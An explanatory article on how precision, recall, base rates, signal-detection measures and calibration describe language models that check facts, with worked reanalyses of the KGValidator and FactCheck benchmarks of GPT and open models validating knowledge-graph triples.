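# Precision and recall in language models that check facts: why they reject true claims or accept false ones

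## How precision and recall describe a model that checks facts

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can check facts. Given a claim and asked whether it is true, the model answers "true", "false" or, if the instructions allow it, something like "not enough information". People use language models to check news stories, database entries and text written by other models. A model used this way, or a larger system built on one, is called a *verifier*.

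A verifier can judge a false claim true, which is a *false acceptance*, or judge a true claim false, which is a *false rejection*. The two errors are rarely equally common, and a single accuracy figure combines them. Precision and recall partly separate them, provided the reader knows how to interpret the two measures together.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses the example claim that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A verifier can check this claim *from memory*, with only the claim in its prompt, if it learned Harrison's birth date and the album's release date in training. It can also check the claim *with evidence*. In that case, a user or a search tool adds a Wikipedia paragraph giving the birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release as November 1968, and the verifier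 only has to read the dates and subtract. The claim is true either way, but the two verdicts may differ. To find out whether a verifier tends to reject true claims or accept false ones, one has to test it on many claims and count the verdicts.

### The four outcomes

Give a verifier a batch of claims whose truth is already known, and every "true" or "false" verdict lands in one of four cells.

| | Verdict "true" | Verdict "false" |
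|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | correct acceptance (TP) | false rejection (FN) |
| Claim is false | false acceptance (FP) | correct rejection (TN) |

TP, FN, FP and TN stand for true positive, false negative, false positive and true negative, where "positive" means the verifier judged the claim true. Precision is the share of claims the verifier judged true that are in fact true. Recall is the share of true claims that the verifier judged true.

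precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Someone looking for errors will care more about the "false" class. Precision for this class is the share of "false" verdicts that are right, TN / (TN + FN), and recall is the share of false claims that the verifier identifies, TN / (TN + FP). *MAD-Fact* (2025) reports separate scores for the two classes in its evaluation of a fact-checker made of several language models that debate each other. Below, precision and recall refer to the "true" class unless stated otherwise.

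For the "true" class, precision and recall have the same numerator, and their denominators differ only in the second term, which is FP for precision and FN for recall. Precision is therefore lower than recall exactly when false acceptances (FP) outnumber false rejections (FN), provided the verifier has accepted at least one true claim. Otherwise, both scores are zero. If the two errors are equally common, precision equals recall. *Evaluation* (2020), an analysis of such measures, derives the same equality for any classifier that gives the positive verdict as often as positives occur. For the "false" class, precision is lower than recall when false rejections outnumber false acceptances.

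F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a little algebra turns it into counts:

F1 for "true" = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for "false" = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

The F1 scores for "true" and "false" both depend on false acceptances (FP) and false rejections (FN) only through their sum. Opitz (2024) points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that macro-F1, the plain average of the two scores, has the same limitation. A verifier with 100 false acceptances and 50 false rejections gets the same F1 for "true" as one with those numbers swapped, so long as both accept the same number of true claims. F1 alone therefore can't show which kind of error a verifier makes more often.

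### Is it true, or does the document support it?

Fact-checking can mean judging whether a claim is true or whether a given document supports it. Rashkin and colleagues test for support by asking whether an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to this source, ..." followed by the claim. They deliberately don't judge whether the claim is true, and they leave the quality of the source to other methods.

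The Harrison paragraph shows how the answers can differ. If a misprint had put the release in November 1967, Harrison would have been 24 according to the paragraph, and the claim would fail the test despite being true. If the paragraph gave his birth date but didn't mention the album, it would neither support nor contradict the claim. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) has a separate class for sentences that are supported by outside knowledge but not by the document, to distinguish them from fabricated sentences, which are supported by neither.

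A verifier with only two verdicts cannot record that a document neither supports nor contradicts a claim. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, therefore uses three: supported, refuted and insufficient. Its prompt allows "refuted" only when the evidence contains a positive statement that contradicts the claim. The paper warns that without this rule, a naive judge treats missing information as refutation and counts too many claims as false.

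The scores can mislead when the reference labels and the verifier apply different standards. If the labels record whether a claim is true but the verifier judges whether the document supports it, every true claim that the document doesn't address can count as a false rejection, even though the verifier read the document correctly. If the labels instead record support, a true claim that the document doesn't support counts as a false acceptance when the verifier accepts it based on what it learned in training.

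### Base rates

The *base rate* of a dataset is the share of its claims that are true. If a verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and it checks 1,000 claims with a base rate of 50%, it accepts 450 true claims and rejects 50. It also accepts 100 false claims and rejects 400. So 400 of its 450 "false" verdicts are right, about 89%.

If the same verifier checks 1,000 claims of which 990 are true, as might happen with a well-edited encyclopedia, it rejects 99 true claims and 8 of the 10 false ones. Only 8 of its 107 "false" verdicts are right, or about 7%. The percentage is this low because there are few false claims to catch and many true ones to reject by mistake.

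The same arithmetic applies to diagnostic tests. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives an example of a test with the same rates as this verifier, used in a population where only 5% have the condition, in which 19% of positive results are right. So if one in twenty claims in a feed of rumours is true, about four in five of this verifier's "true" verdicts would be wrong.

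Recall for each class is calculated only from claims in that class, so unlike precision, it doesn't directly depend on the proportion of true and false claims. For this reason, *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends using balanced accuracy, the average of the two recalls, to choose which language model should grade other models. Recall can still shift indirectly with the composition of a population, as *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes for medical tests. For example, true claims about obscure villages are harder to check than true claims about capitals, so a larger share of village claims can lower a model's recall on true claims.

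Comparing precision with recall can also mislead, because which score is higher depends on the counts of the two kinds of mistake, not their rates. The verifier accepts one false claim in five and rejects one true claim in ten on both sets. On the balanced set, this produces 100 false acceptances and 50 false rejections, so its precision of 82% is lower than its recall of 90%. On the set with 99% true claims, it produces 2 false acceptances and 99 false rejections, and precision rises to 99.8% while recall stays at 90%. At these error rates, precision is higher than recall when more than two thirds of the claims are true.

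The way out is to work back to the rates. The false-rejection rate is 1 − recall. With P for precision, R for recall and b for the base rate,

false-acceptance rate = R × b / (1 − b) × (1 − P) / P

For the balanced set, the formula gives 0.9 × 1 × 0.222, or 20%, as expected. When nearly all claims are true, the result depends on decimal places of P that published tables usually round off.

### Prior belief plus evidence

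A simple model of belief helps explain why a verifier makes both kinds of error. The verifier's *prior* is the probability it assigns to a claim before it has any evidence. The prior is specific to one model and one claim, unlike the base rate, which describes a dataset. Evidence then raises or lowers this probability, and the verifier answers "true" if the result is above a *threshold*.

Odds make the arithmetic easy. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 50% is 1 to 1 and 90% is 9 to 1. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence speaks for the claim: the probability of finding such evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, then says

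log-odds after evidence = prior log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio

Dividing Bayes' theorem for "true" by Bayes' theorem for "false" cancels the overall probability of the evidence, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. With several independent pieces of evidence, their log likelihood ratios add up. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves this additive form for a monitor that follows a model's reasoning step by step.

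Set the threshold at 50%, where the log-odds are zero, and try two claims.

Suppose a claim is true but surprising, and the verifier gives it a prior probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The verifier then reads a document that favours the claim 10 to 1, which raises the odds to 10 to 19, or a probability of about 34%. It rejects the claim despite the good evidence in its prompt.

The second claim is false but plausible. The verifier's prior probability that it is true is 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and the document is five times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The odds fall to 9 to 5, a probability of about 64%, so the verifier accepts the claim even though the evidence contradicts it.

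In neither case did the verifier misjudge the document. It updated correctly, and the evidence was too weak to overturn the prior. The surprising claim needed a likelihood ratio above 19; a second, independent document of the same strength would have taken it to 84%. (Two articles copied from one press release are not independent, and counting both would be a mistake of its own.)

Real models may not follow Bayes' theorem. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures how closely they do by correlating the updates that the theorem prescribes with the updates that models make. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) allows for departures by multiplying the prior log-odds by 1 + a, where a = 0 is the Bayesian case. With a = 0.5, the verifier overweights its prior, and the surprising claim ends near 11% instead of 34%. With a = −0.5, it underweights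 its prior, and the same claim reaches about 70% and passes. A false rejection can therefore come from a low prior that the model weights correctly, a prior that it overweights, or a misjudged document, and the cause can't be identified from the verdict alone.

### Discrimination and threshold

No threshold would make the verifier right about both claims, because it scored the false claim higher than the true one. At a threshold of 30% it accepts both, and at 70% it rejects both. Scoring the claims in the wrong order is a failure of *discrimination*, the ability to separate true claims from false ones whatever the threshold.

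Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, expresses this distinction as two numbers. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to people judging true and false statements, where the two numbers are called "truth sensitivity" and "acceptance threshold". Each claim has a position on a scale of how true it looks to the verifier. True claims tend to be higher on the scale than false ones, but the two distributions overlap. Truth sensitivity, or discrimination, is the distance between the distributions, measured in units of their spread. The acceptance threshold is the point on the scale above which the verifier accepts a claim.

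Let H be the share of true claims accepted, which is recall, and F the share of false claims accepted. Let z convert a share into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. In the form that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give for models deciding whether to act,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here d′ ("d-prime") measures discrimination, and the criterion c measures where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between the score distributions for true and false claims. The verifier is lenient if c is negative and strict if it is positive. At c = 0 the two error rates are equal, but this is not the same as a belief threshold of 50%.

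The verifier from the base-rate example accepts 90% of true claims (z = 1.28) and 20% of false ones (z = −0.84), which gives d′ = 2.12 and c = −0.22. We can compare it with a stricter verifier that accepts 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones by testing both on 500 true and 500 false claims.

| | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| False-rejection rate | 10% | 20% |
| False-acceptance rate | 20% | 10% |
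| Precision / recall, "true" | 82% / 90% | 89% / 80% |
| Precision / recall, "false" | 89% / 80% | 82% / 90% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| c | −0.22 | +0.22 |

The two verifiers have identical accuracy, macro-F1 and d′. Only c and the separate precision and recall figures show that they make opposite mistakes. Raw accuracy is even more misleading when most of the claims in a test are false, because a verifier that answers "no" to everything is right about every false claim. *GeoContext* (2026) makes this point about models that confirm or deny where a photograph was taken.

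The value of c depends on the prompt as well as on the model. In *Represented but misread* (2026), changing the base rate stated to the models moved c much more than d′. The value also reflects any tendency towards one answer, including a simple bias towards the word "no", which Dong and colleagues separate out by asking the same question in reverse. The formulas assume that the distributions for true and false claims are equally wide. This assumption failed for all three models in Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), so small differences in d′ or c deserve little weight. If a verifier accepts all or none of the claims in a class, z is infinite, so analysts usually add half a claim to each of the four cells before calculating it.

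### Calibration

Many verifiers give a confidence along with the verdict, or researchers read one from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. *Calibration* is the match between that confidence and how often the verifier is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain it with a weather forecaster, an example they take from the statistician Philip Dawid: among the days on which the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70%, it should rain on about 70%, and so on for every other figure. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, put the same condition formally. For every p between 0 and 1,

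P(claim is true | verifier's probability = p) = p

A verifier can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination, meaning that it cannot tell true claims from false ones. This happens, for example, when half the claims in a dataset are true and the verifier gives every claim a probability of 50%. Cacioli makes this objection to using calibration error to score language models.

Good calibration also does not make the two mistakes equally common. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 claims. It gives 600 of them a 70% probability of being true, and 420 of those are true. It gives the other 400 a probability of 20%, and 80 of those are true. The verifier is perfectly calibrated, and half of the claims are true. With a threshold of 50%, it accepts the first group and rejects the second. It therefore accepts 180 of the 500 false claims (36%) and rejects 80 of the 500 true ones (16%), which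 gives a c of −0.32.

The imbalance appears when the verifier turns probabilities into verdicts. Its average doubt about the true claims is 38%, and so is its average belief in the false ones. A yes-or-no verdict throws those degrees away: a claim at 70% and a claim at 99% both count simply as "true". When the base rate is not one half, even the averages part company. Pleiss and colleagues give the relation for a calibrated classifier, where b is again the base rate:

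average doubt about true claims = (1 − b) / b × average belief in false claims

If 90% of the claims are true, the average doubt is one ninth of the average belief.

Calibration does guarantee a minimum precision. According to *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), if a calibrated verifier accepts every claim it scores at or above a threshold t, at least a share t of its "true" verdicts and more than a share 1 − t of its "false" verdicts are right. The verifier above reaches 70% and 80%, well over the 50% minimum for a 50% threshold. The verifier whose "false" verdicts were right 7% of the time could not have been calibrated for that nearly all-true dataset if it used the same threshold. A calibrated verifier would have said "false" far less often on that dataset.

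The verifier gives the surprising claim a 34% chance of being true. If the verifier is calibrated, about a third of the claims it rates at 34% are true. When it can only accept or reject, its best option is to reject them all, which means wrongly rejecting the true ones.

### Scoring abstentions

A third verdict, *abstention*, lets a verifier decline such cases, but someone has to decide how to score it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention, with t stated in the prompt. A model that is right with probability p earns p points on average by answering, so answering scores better than abstaining on average only when p is above t. An equivalent scale gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer,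 which is −3 when t = 0.75.

For a verifier, this means answering "true" above t, answering "false" below 1 − t, and abstaining in between. With t = 0.75, it would abstain on both worked claims, which are at 34% and 64%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) averages the second scale over all replies, so a model that always abstains scores zero. On 100 claims with t = 0.75, a verifier with 60 right, 10 wrong and 30 abstentions scores 0.30. One that answers every claim and gets 70 right scores −0.20, despite its higher accuracy.

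Precision and recall also need a convention for abstentions. If recall still divides by all the true claims, abstaining on a true claim lowers recall but does not change precision. Precision is then below recall only when false acceptances outnumber false rejections and abstentions on true claims combined. If the scorer drops abstentions, precision is below recall only when false acceptances outnumber false rejections, as before, but both scores describe only the claims that the verifier answered.

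## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 checking database facts from memory and from sources

A *knowledge graph* is a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Tim Robbins, gender, male). Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister project, is a large public example. Programs can add triples automatically but make mistakes, and paying people to check every addition is expensive. *KGValidator* (Boylan, Mangla and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to check the triples instead.

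Their study, published in April 2024, is an early one that shows the imbalance in both directions. Given the same facts and prompt, GPT-3.5 accepted most of the false triples and GPT-4 missed many of the true ones. Both models date from January 2024 and OpenAI has long since replaced them, so the scores below are weak evidence of how current models would do.

### Datasets, sources and verdicts

Boylan and colleagues took only 150 triples from each of five datasets because of the cost and rate limits of OpenAI's service. FB15K-237N comes from Freebase, a knowledge graph that Wikidata succeeded. Wiki27K and CoDEx-S come from Wikidata. WN18RR describes relations between English words, and UMLS between medical concepts.

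Knowledge graphs contain only statements that somebody took to be true, so anyone building a test has to produce the false ones. In *CoDEx*, Safavi and Koutra (2020) did this for CoDEx-S by having graph-completion programs guess the missing object of a triple. They kept highly ranked guesses of the right type that were not already in the graph, then labelled them by hand. The resulting false triples are plausible, such as that Chopin's occupation is conductor or that Vatican City is a member of UNESCO (it is a World Heritage Site but not a member state). In *Do Pre-trained Models Benefit Knowledge Graph Completion?*, Lv, Lin and colleagues (2022) built FB15K-237N and Wiki27K. They also made a harder version of FB15K-237N with more plausible false triples, but KGValidator used the ordinary version.

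Each model checked the triples in five settings:

- from memory;
- with Wikidata;
- with web pages;
- with Wikidata and web pages;
- with Wikipedia and Wikidata.

For Wikidata, the system searched for the subject's name and took the top result. It removed properties that only link to other databases, turned the rest into text and retrieved the passages most similar to the triple. If the search found nothing, the model relied on memory. For the web, the system searched DuckDuckGo for the whole triple and picked passages from the top results in the same way.

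The model then had to give a reason and one of three verdicts: true, false or "Not enough information to say". Boylan and colleagues did not ask the models how confident they were, so their results can't show whether either model was calibrated.

The same general prompt was used for all the datasets, to avoid tuning it to the test, and its wording was lenient. The model was to accept "a range of correct answers" where nuance allowed, and to record in the verdict field whether the triple was "generally valid". If the sources were not informative enough, it was to use common sense. So even when the model was given sources, its verdict could rest on memory, and it was judging whether the triple was true rather than whether the retrieved text supported it.

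### What the sources changed

When checking facts from memory, GPT-3.5 had higher recall than precision on all five datasets. GPT-4 had higher precision than recall on every dataset except UMLS. The table gives precision and then recall for the three datasets about people, places and organisations.

| Model and source | FB15K-237N | Wiki27K | CoDEx-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, memory | 0.58 / 0.97 | 0.63 / 1.00 | 0.52 / 0.97 |
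| GPT-3.5, Wikidata | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.86 / 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5, Wikipedia and Wikidata | 0.85 / 0.69 | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.81 / 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5, web | 0.76 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.91 | 0.74 / 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5, Wikidata and web | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.78 / 0.87 | 0.87 / 0.97 |
| GPT-4, memory | 0.87 / 0.72 | 0.95 / 0.76 | 0.87 / 0.81 |
| GPT-4, Wikidata | 0.89 / 0.64 | 0.97 / 0.75 | 0.93 / 0.87 |
| GPT-4, Wikipedia and Wikidata | 0.90 / 0.59 | 0.97 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.83 |
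| GPT-4, web | 0.92 / 0.72 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.84 |
| GPT-4, Wikidata and web | 0.92 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 0.77 | 0.93 / 0.85 |

Every source raised GPT-3.5's precision on these datasets but usually lowered its recall. The exception is CoDEx-S with Wikidata and the web, where precision rose from 0.52 to 0.87, recall stayed at 0.97, and accuracy rose from 54% to 91%.

That result probably flatters the method. CoDEx-S is drawn from Wikidata, so the page that the system retrieves may contain the very triple in question. A verifier checking a newly extracted fact wouldn't have this advantage. (Oddly, the same advantage was worth little on Wiki27K, where Wikidata alone raised GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 71% to 74%. Taking the top search result for a name can bring up the wrong person or place, which may be part of the reason.)

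Sources helped GPT-4 less than GPT-3.5. On FB15K-237N, web pages raised its precision from 0.87 to 0.92 and left recall at 0.72, while Wikipedia and Wikidata together lowered recall to 0.59. On CoDEx-S, its recall improved in every setting with sources, but by at most six points. So with sources, GPT-4 still missed most of the true triples it had missed from memory. In the later FactCheck benchmark, by contrast, search results led models to accept true facts they had rejected from memory.

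Boylan and colleagues also tried Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in its 70-billion-parameter chat version. It answered "true" to nearly everything. Recall was 1.0 in all settings on the three datasets they tried, and precision stayed close to 0.5. One triple gave the gender of the magician Ricky Jay as female. Llama 2 wrote in its reason that Jay "identifies as male" and still returned the verdict "true". The model evidently had the fact it needed but failed to base its verdict on it.

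On UMLS, sources didn't help either GPT model much. GPT-3.5 scored 50% from memory and between 50% and 55% with sources, while GPT-4 scored 59% from memory and at best 64% with sources. One true triple in this dataset is (age group, performs, social behavior). Web pages are unlikely to confirm this triple because it records how the makers of a medical classification chose to connect their categories.

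Another study's results support this explanation. In *Making Large Language Models Perform Better in Knowledge Graph Completion*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested RotatE, a much simpler method that learns only from the triples in a graph, and it reached 92% accuracy on UMLS. The answers can be learned from patterns in the graph, and general medical knowledge is a poor substitute for those patterns.

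### Threshold and discrimination

Precision and recall show which error is more common, but not whether GPT-3.5 was worse than GPT-4 at telling true claims from false ones or just accepted claims more readily. Distinguishing these explanations requires the false-acceptance rates, which Boylan and colleagues don't report. The rest of this section therefore calculates those rates from the published scores and uses them to derive d′ and c.

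Suppose half of the 150 triples in each dataset are true. On FB15K-237N, the formula from the previous section then gives

GPT-3.5: 0.97 × 0.42 / 0.58 = 0.70

GPT-4: 0.72 × 0.13 / 0.87 = 0.11

To the nearest whole triple, GPT-3.5 accepted 73 of the 75 true triples and 53 of the 75 false ones. GPT-4 accepted 54 true ones and 8 false ones. These counts give the published accuracies of 63% and 81%. A split of 75 true and 75 false triples reproduces the accuracy for all ten combinations of model and source on FB15K-237N. It fits Wiki27K only approximately, because a recall of 0.86 is impossible with exactly 75 true triples.

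The next table applies the same calculation to the models' answers from memory on all five datasets. GPT-3.5 accepted every true triple in Wiki27K, so the table uses the half-claim correction throughout. "FA" is the false-acceptance rate before that correction. A negative c means a lenient threshold.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5: FA | d′ | c | GPT-4: FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237N | 71% | 1.30 | −1.19 | 11% | 1.79 | +0.32 |
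| Wiki27K | 59% | 2.26 | −1.35 | 4% | 2.38 | +0.49 |
| CoDEx-S | 89% | 0.62 | −1.53 | 12% | 2.03 | +0.14 |
| WN18RR | 81% | 0.96 | −1.36 | 1% | 3.43 | +0.35 |
| UMLS | 97% | 0.00 | −1.84 | 59% | 0.52 | −0.48 |

On FB15K-237N and Wiki27K, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ much more in their threshold for accepting a triple than in their ability to tell true triples from false ones. On Wiki27K their d′ values, which measure that ability, are almost the same, but GPT-3.5 accepted more than half of the false triples and GPT-4 accepted hardly any.

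The gap in c between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is between about 1.4 and 1.8 on every dataset, while the gap in d′ ranges from 0.1 on Wiki27K to 2.5 on WN18RR. So GPT-4 was consistently stricter than GPT-3.5 by a similar amount, but its advantage in telling true from false depended heavily on the subject. Even so, GPT-4 was not strict on UMLS, where it accepted 59% of the false triples.

Boylan and colleagues attribute GPT-3.5's "unquestioned acceptance" of triples to the limits of its inherent knowledge. This explanation fits the results on CoDEx-S and UMLS, where GPT-3.5's d′ was low, better than those on FB15K-237N, where its d′ was 1.30. A verifier with that d′ and a neutral threshold (c = 0) would be right about 74% of the time, but GPT-3.5 was right 63% of the time. A good part of its shortfall on FB15K-237N therefore came from saying "true" too readily, even though it could partly tell true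 triples from false ones.

The effect of evidence on FB15K-237N points the same way.

| GPT-3.5 on FB15K-237N | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1.30 | −1.19 |
| Wikidata | 1.39 | −0.04 |
| Web | 1.64 | −0.21 |
| Wikidata and web | 1.80 | +0.02 |
| Wikipedia and Wikidata | 1.65 | +0.33 |

Wikidata barely changed GPT-3.5's discrimination (d′), but it moved the threshold (c) from very lenient to neutral. Accuracy rose to 76%, about what the model would have achieved with a neutral threshold and no source. With Wikipedia added, c was almost exactly the same as GPT-4's from memory. The web improved discrimination somewhat, most of all when combined with Wikidata.

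The apparent shift in GPT-3.5's threshold has two possible explanations. GPT-3.5 may have become more demanding when it had documents to read, or it may have treated a fact's absence from the documents as a reason to doubt it, which would lower its belief in true and false triples alike. Both would raise c. With Wikidata, GPT-3.5 rejected 34 more false triples than it did from memory, but it also accepted 15 fewer true ones, which is what one would expect if missing information counted against a claim.

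On CoDEx-S, by contrast, using Wikidata and the web raised GPT-3.5's d′ from 0.62 to about 2.9 and moved c from −1.53 to about −0.4. It still accepted 73 of the 75 true triples, but false acceptances fell from 67 to 11. A change of threshold alone couldn't have done this; the documents gave GPT-3.5 information that it either lacked or couldn't use from memory.

### Small samples and uncertain labels

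Each dataset has only 75 true triples, so a recall of 0.72 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Many differences in the precision and recall table are smaller. For example, GPT-4's recall on FB15K-237N was 0.72 from memory and 0.64 with Wikidata, a difference of six triples.

If we treat the two models' results as independent, the gap in the threshold c on FB15K-237N is 1.5 ± 0.4 and the gap in d′ is 0.5 ± 0.8 (95% confidence intervals). GPT-4 was therefore clearly stricter on this dataset, but it is unclear from these data whether it was also better at telling true claims from false ones. Both calculations rely on the equal-width assumption, which failed for the models Cacioli tested.

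The labels also contain some errors. Lv and colleagues found that about 5% of supposedly false triples were true when people checked them. If KGValidator's sample from FB15K-237N included unchecked triples, perhaps four of its 75 false ones were mislabelled. That would hardly affect GPT-3.5's count of 53 false acceptances, but it could account for a large share of GPT-4's eight.

For CoDEx-S, Safavi and Koutra asked two outside annotators to judge 100 candidate false triples, and their labels agreed with the annotators' 89.5% of the time. In most of the disagreements, Safavi and Koutra had labelled the triple true and the annotator had labelled it false. They were therefore cautious about calling triples false, so the false triples they kept are probably reliable. But some depend on fine distinctions. One gives American English as an official language of Lesotho, where the right answer is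 English. A model told to accept a range of correct answers might reasonably accept that triple.

### Abstentions counted as rejections

Another possible reason for GPT-4's low recall is that it answered "Not enough information to say" about some true triples. Boylan and colleagues don't say in the paper or its appendix how often either model chose this verdict or how they scored it.

On FB15K-237N, GPT-4 accepted 54 true triples from memory and did not accept 67 false ones. Counting all of these as correct gives 121 out of 150, or 81%, which matches the published accuracy. One fewer correct answer would have given 80%. So if there were equal numbers of true and false triples, the scoring must have counted all 67 as correct. Either GPT-4 never abstained on a false triple, or the scoring treated an abstention as a verdict of "false".

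In the second case, GPT-4 may have said it couldn't judge some of the 21 true triples it missed, so its false-rejection rate of 28% is an upper limit. If half of the 21 were abstentions, GPT-4 would have wrongly denied only about 14% of the true triples. The value of c would stay the same, but it would measure GPT-4's reluctance to say "true", which differs slightly from a readiness to say "false".

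The difference between an abstention and a rejection may not matter much for KGValidator's intended use, though someone who asks a chatbot whether a fact is true would notice it. KGValidator writes a triple to the database if it passes and can flag it for review if it doesn't, so both outcomes send the triple to a person.

The scoring may also have varied between runs. When Llama 2 checked Wiki27K triples against web pages, it had a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 1.0. A precision that low is impossible if half of the scored triples are true, since even a model that accepts everything would have a precision of 0.50. Some true triples were probably missing from that run.

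### The opposite result for GPT-3.5

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 from memory on the full test sets of three of the same datasets. Half of the triples were true, and the model had to answer true or false. On FB15K-237N, with 8,226 true and 8,226 false triples, its precision was 0.87 and its recall was 0.24. In KGValidator, its precision was 0.58 and its recall was 0.97.

| GPT-3.5 from memory | Zhang and colleagues: recall | FA | d′ | c | KGValidator: d′ | c |
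|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237N | 24% | 4% | 1.08 | +1.25 | 1.30 | −1.19 |
| CoDEx-S | 17% | 8% | 0.48 | +1.20 | 0.62 | −1.53 |
| UMLS | 41% | 6% | 1.36 | +0.92 | 0.00 | −1.84 |

On FB15K-237N and CoDEx-S, GPT-3.5 distinguished true claims from false ones about equally well in both studies, but its threshold for accepting a claim was very low in one and very high in the other. This threshold, c, differs between the studies by at least 2.4 on all three datasets, more than it differs between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 anywhere within KGValidator. GPT-3.5 is therefore not lenient in general, and GPT-4's strictness may not hold under a different prompt.

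KGValidator's lenient wording is the most obvious possible cause of the difference, but the studies also used different samples and answer formats, and may have used different versions of GPT-3.5. A change in the threshold for accepting claims would not fully explain the UMLS results, because GPT-3.5 could not tell true claims from false ones at all in KGValidator but did so fairly well in the earlier test.

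The results depend on the model as well as the prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked Alpaca, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, the same kind of true-or-false question. On FB15K-237N, Alpaca accepted 97% of the true triples and about 85% of the false ones, whereas GPT-3.5 had rejected three quarters of the true ones.

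## The FactCheck benchmark: true facts rejected from memory, recovered with search results

KGValidator's samples of 150 triples were too small to confirm most of the differences between its models. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation* (Shami, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) describes a similar test, FactCheck, on 13,530 facts. In the clearest result, GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, rejected almost two thirds of the true facts in one dataset when it worked from memory, but only about a tenth when it had search results to read.

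Shami and colleagues' paper appeared in February 2026, but the five models it tests date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. They are GPT-4o mini and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Google's Gemma2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama3.1 and Mistral's 7B model.

### Datasets and prompts

FactCheck takes its facts from three existing collections.

| | FactBench | DBpedia | YAGO |
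|---|---|---|---|
| True facts | 1,500 | 7,949 | 1,375 |
| False facts | 1,300 | 1,395 | 11 |
| Base rate | 54% | 85% | 99% |
| Different relations | 10 | 1,092 | 16 |

The exact counts come from *Large Language Models as Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimators* (Segala, 2024), a University of Padua master's thesis that contributed to the FactCheck tests in which models judge facts from memory.

FactBench's makers created its false facts by taking true ones and replacing the subject, the object, both, the relation or all three. Segala suspects that this makes them easier to spot. The false facts in DBpedia and YAGO are real mistakes in those knowledge graphs. Programs build DBpedia from Wikipedia articles, and they sometimes misread a name or link two things by the wrong relation.

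Each model judged the facts from memory with three prompts. The direct prompt contains the fact and requires an answer of "T" or "F", with no option to abstain. The guided prompt adds instructions on the answer format, and the system prompts the model again if its answer doesn't follow them. The few-shot prompt adds to the guided prompt a few example facts with their correct verdicts.

In the fourth setting, the models had evidence from the web. Gemma2 turned each triple into an ordinary sentence and wrote up to ten questions about it, and a ranking model picked the three questions closest to the sentence. Shami and colleagues sent the sentence and the three questions to Google and saved up to 100 results for each. This produced over two million documents, or about 155 per fact. A second ranking model chose the ten most relevant documents for each fact, and the system cut them into short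 overlapping passages for the verifier's prompt.

Before ranking the documents, the system removed pages from the knowledge graph's own source, such as Wikipedia articles for DBpedia and FactBench facts. KGValidator had no such filter when it checked Wikidata triples against Wikidata. (Copies of Wikipedia text on other websites may still have slipped through.)

### Recovering the error rates from F1

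Shami and colleagues report F1 for true facts and F1 for false facts, but not precision or recall. Readers can calculate precision and recall from the two F1 scores and the numbers of true and false facts.

On FactBench, GPT-4o mini scored 0.52 for true facts and 0.72 for false ones with the direct prompt. Let E be its total number of mistakes, FP + FN. Solving the two F1 formulas for the correct verdicts gives

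TP = E × F1(true) / (2 × (1 − F1(true))) = E × 0.52 / 0.96 = 0.542E

TN = E × F1(false) / (2 × (1 − F1(false))) = E × 0.72 / 0.56 = 1.286E

Correct verdicts and mistakes add up to 2,800. If E is the number of mistakes, then 2.827E = 2,800 and E is about 990. GPT-4o mini therefore accepted about 536 of the 1,500 true facts and rejected 964. It accepted about 27 of the 1,300 false facts and rejected 1,273. Its recall was 36% and its precision was 95%.

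With search results, the scores were 0.91 and 0.90. The same steps give about 265 mistakes, a recall of 0.89 and a precision of 0.93.

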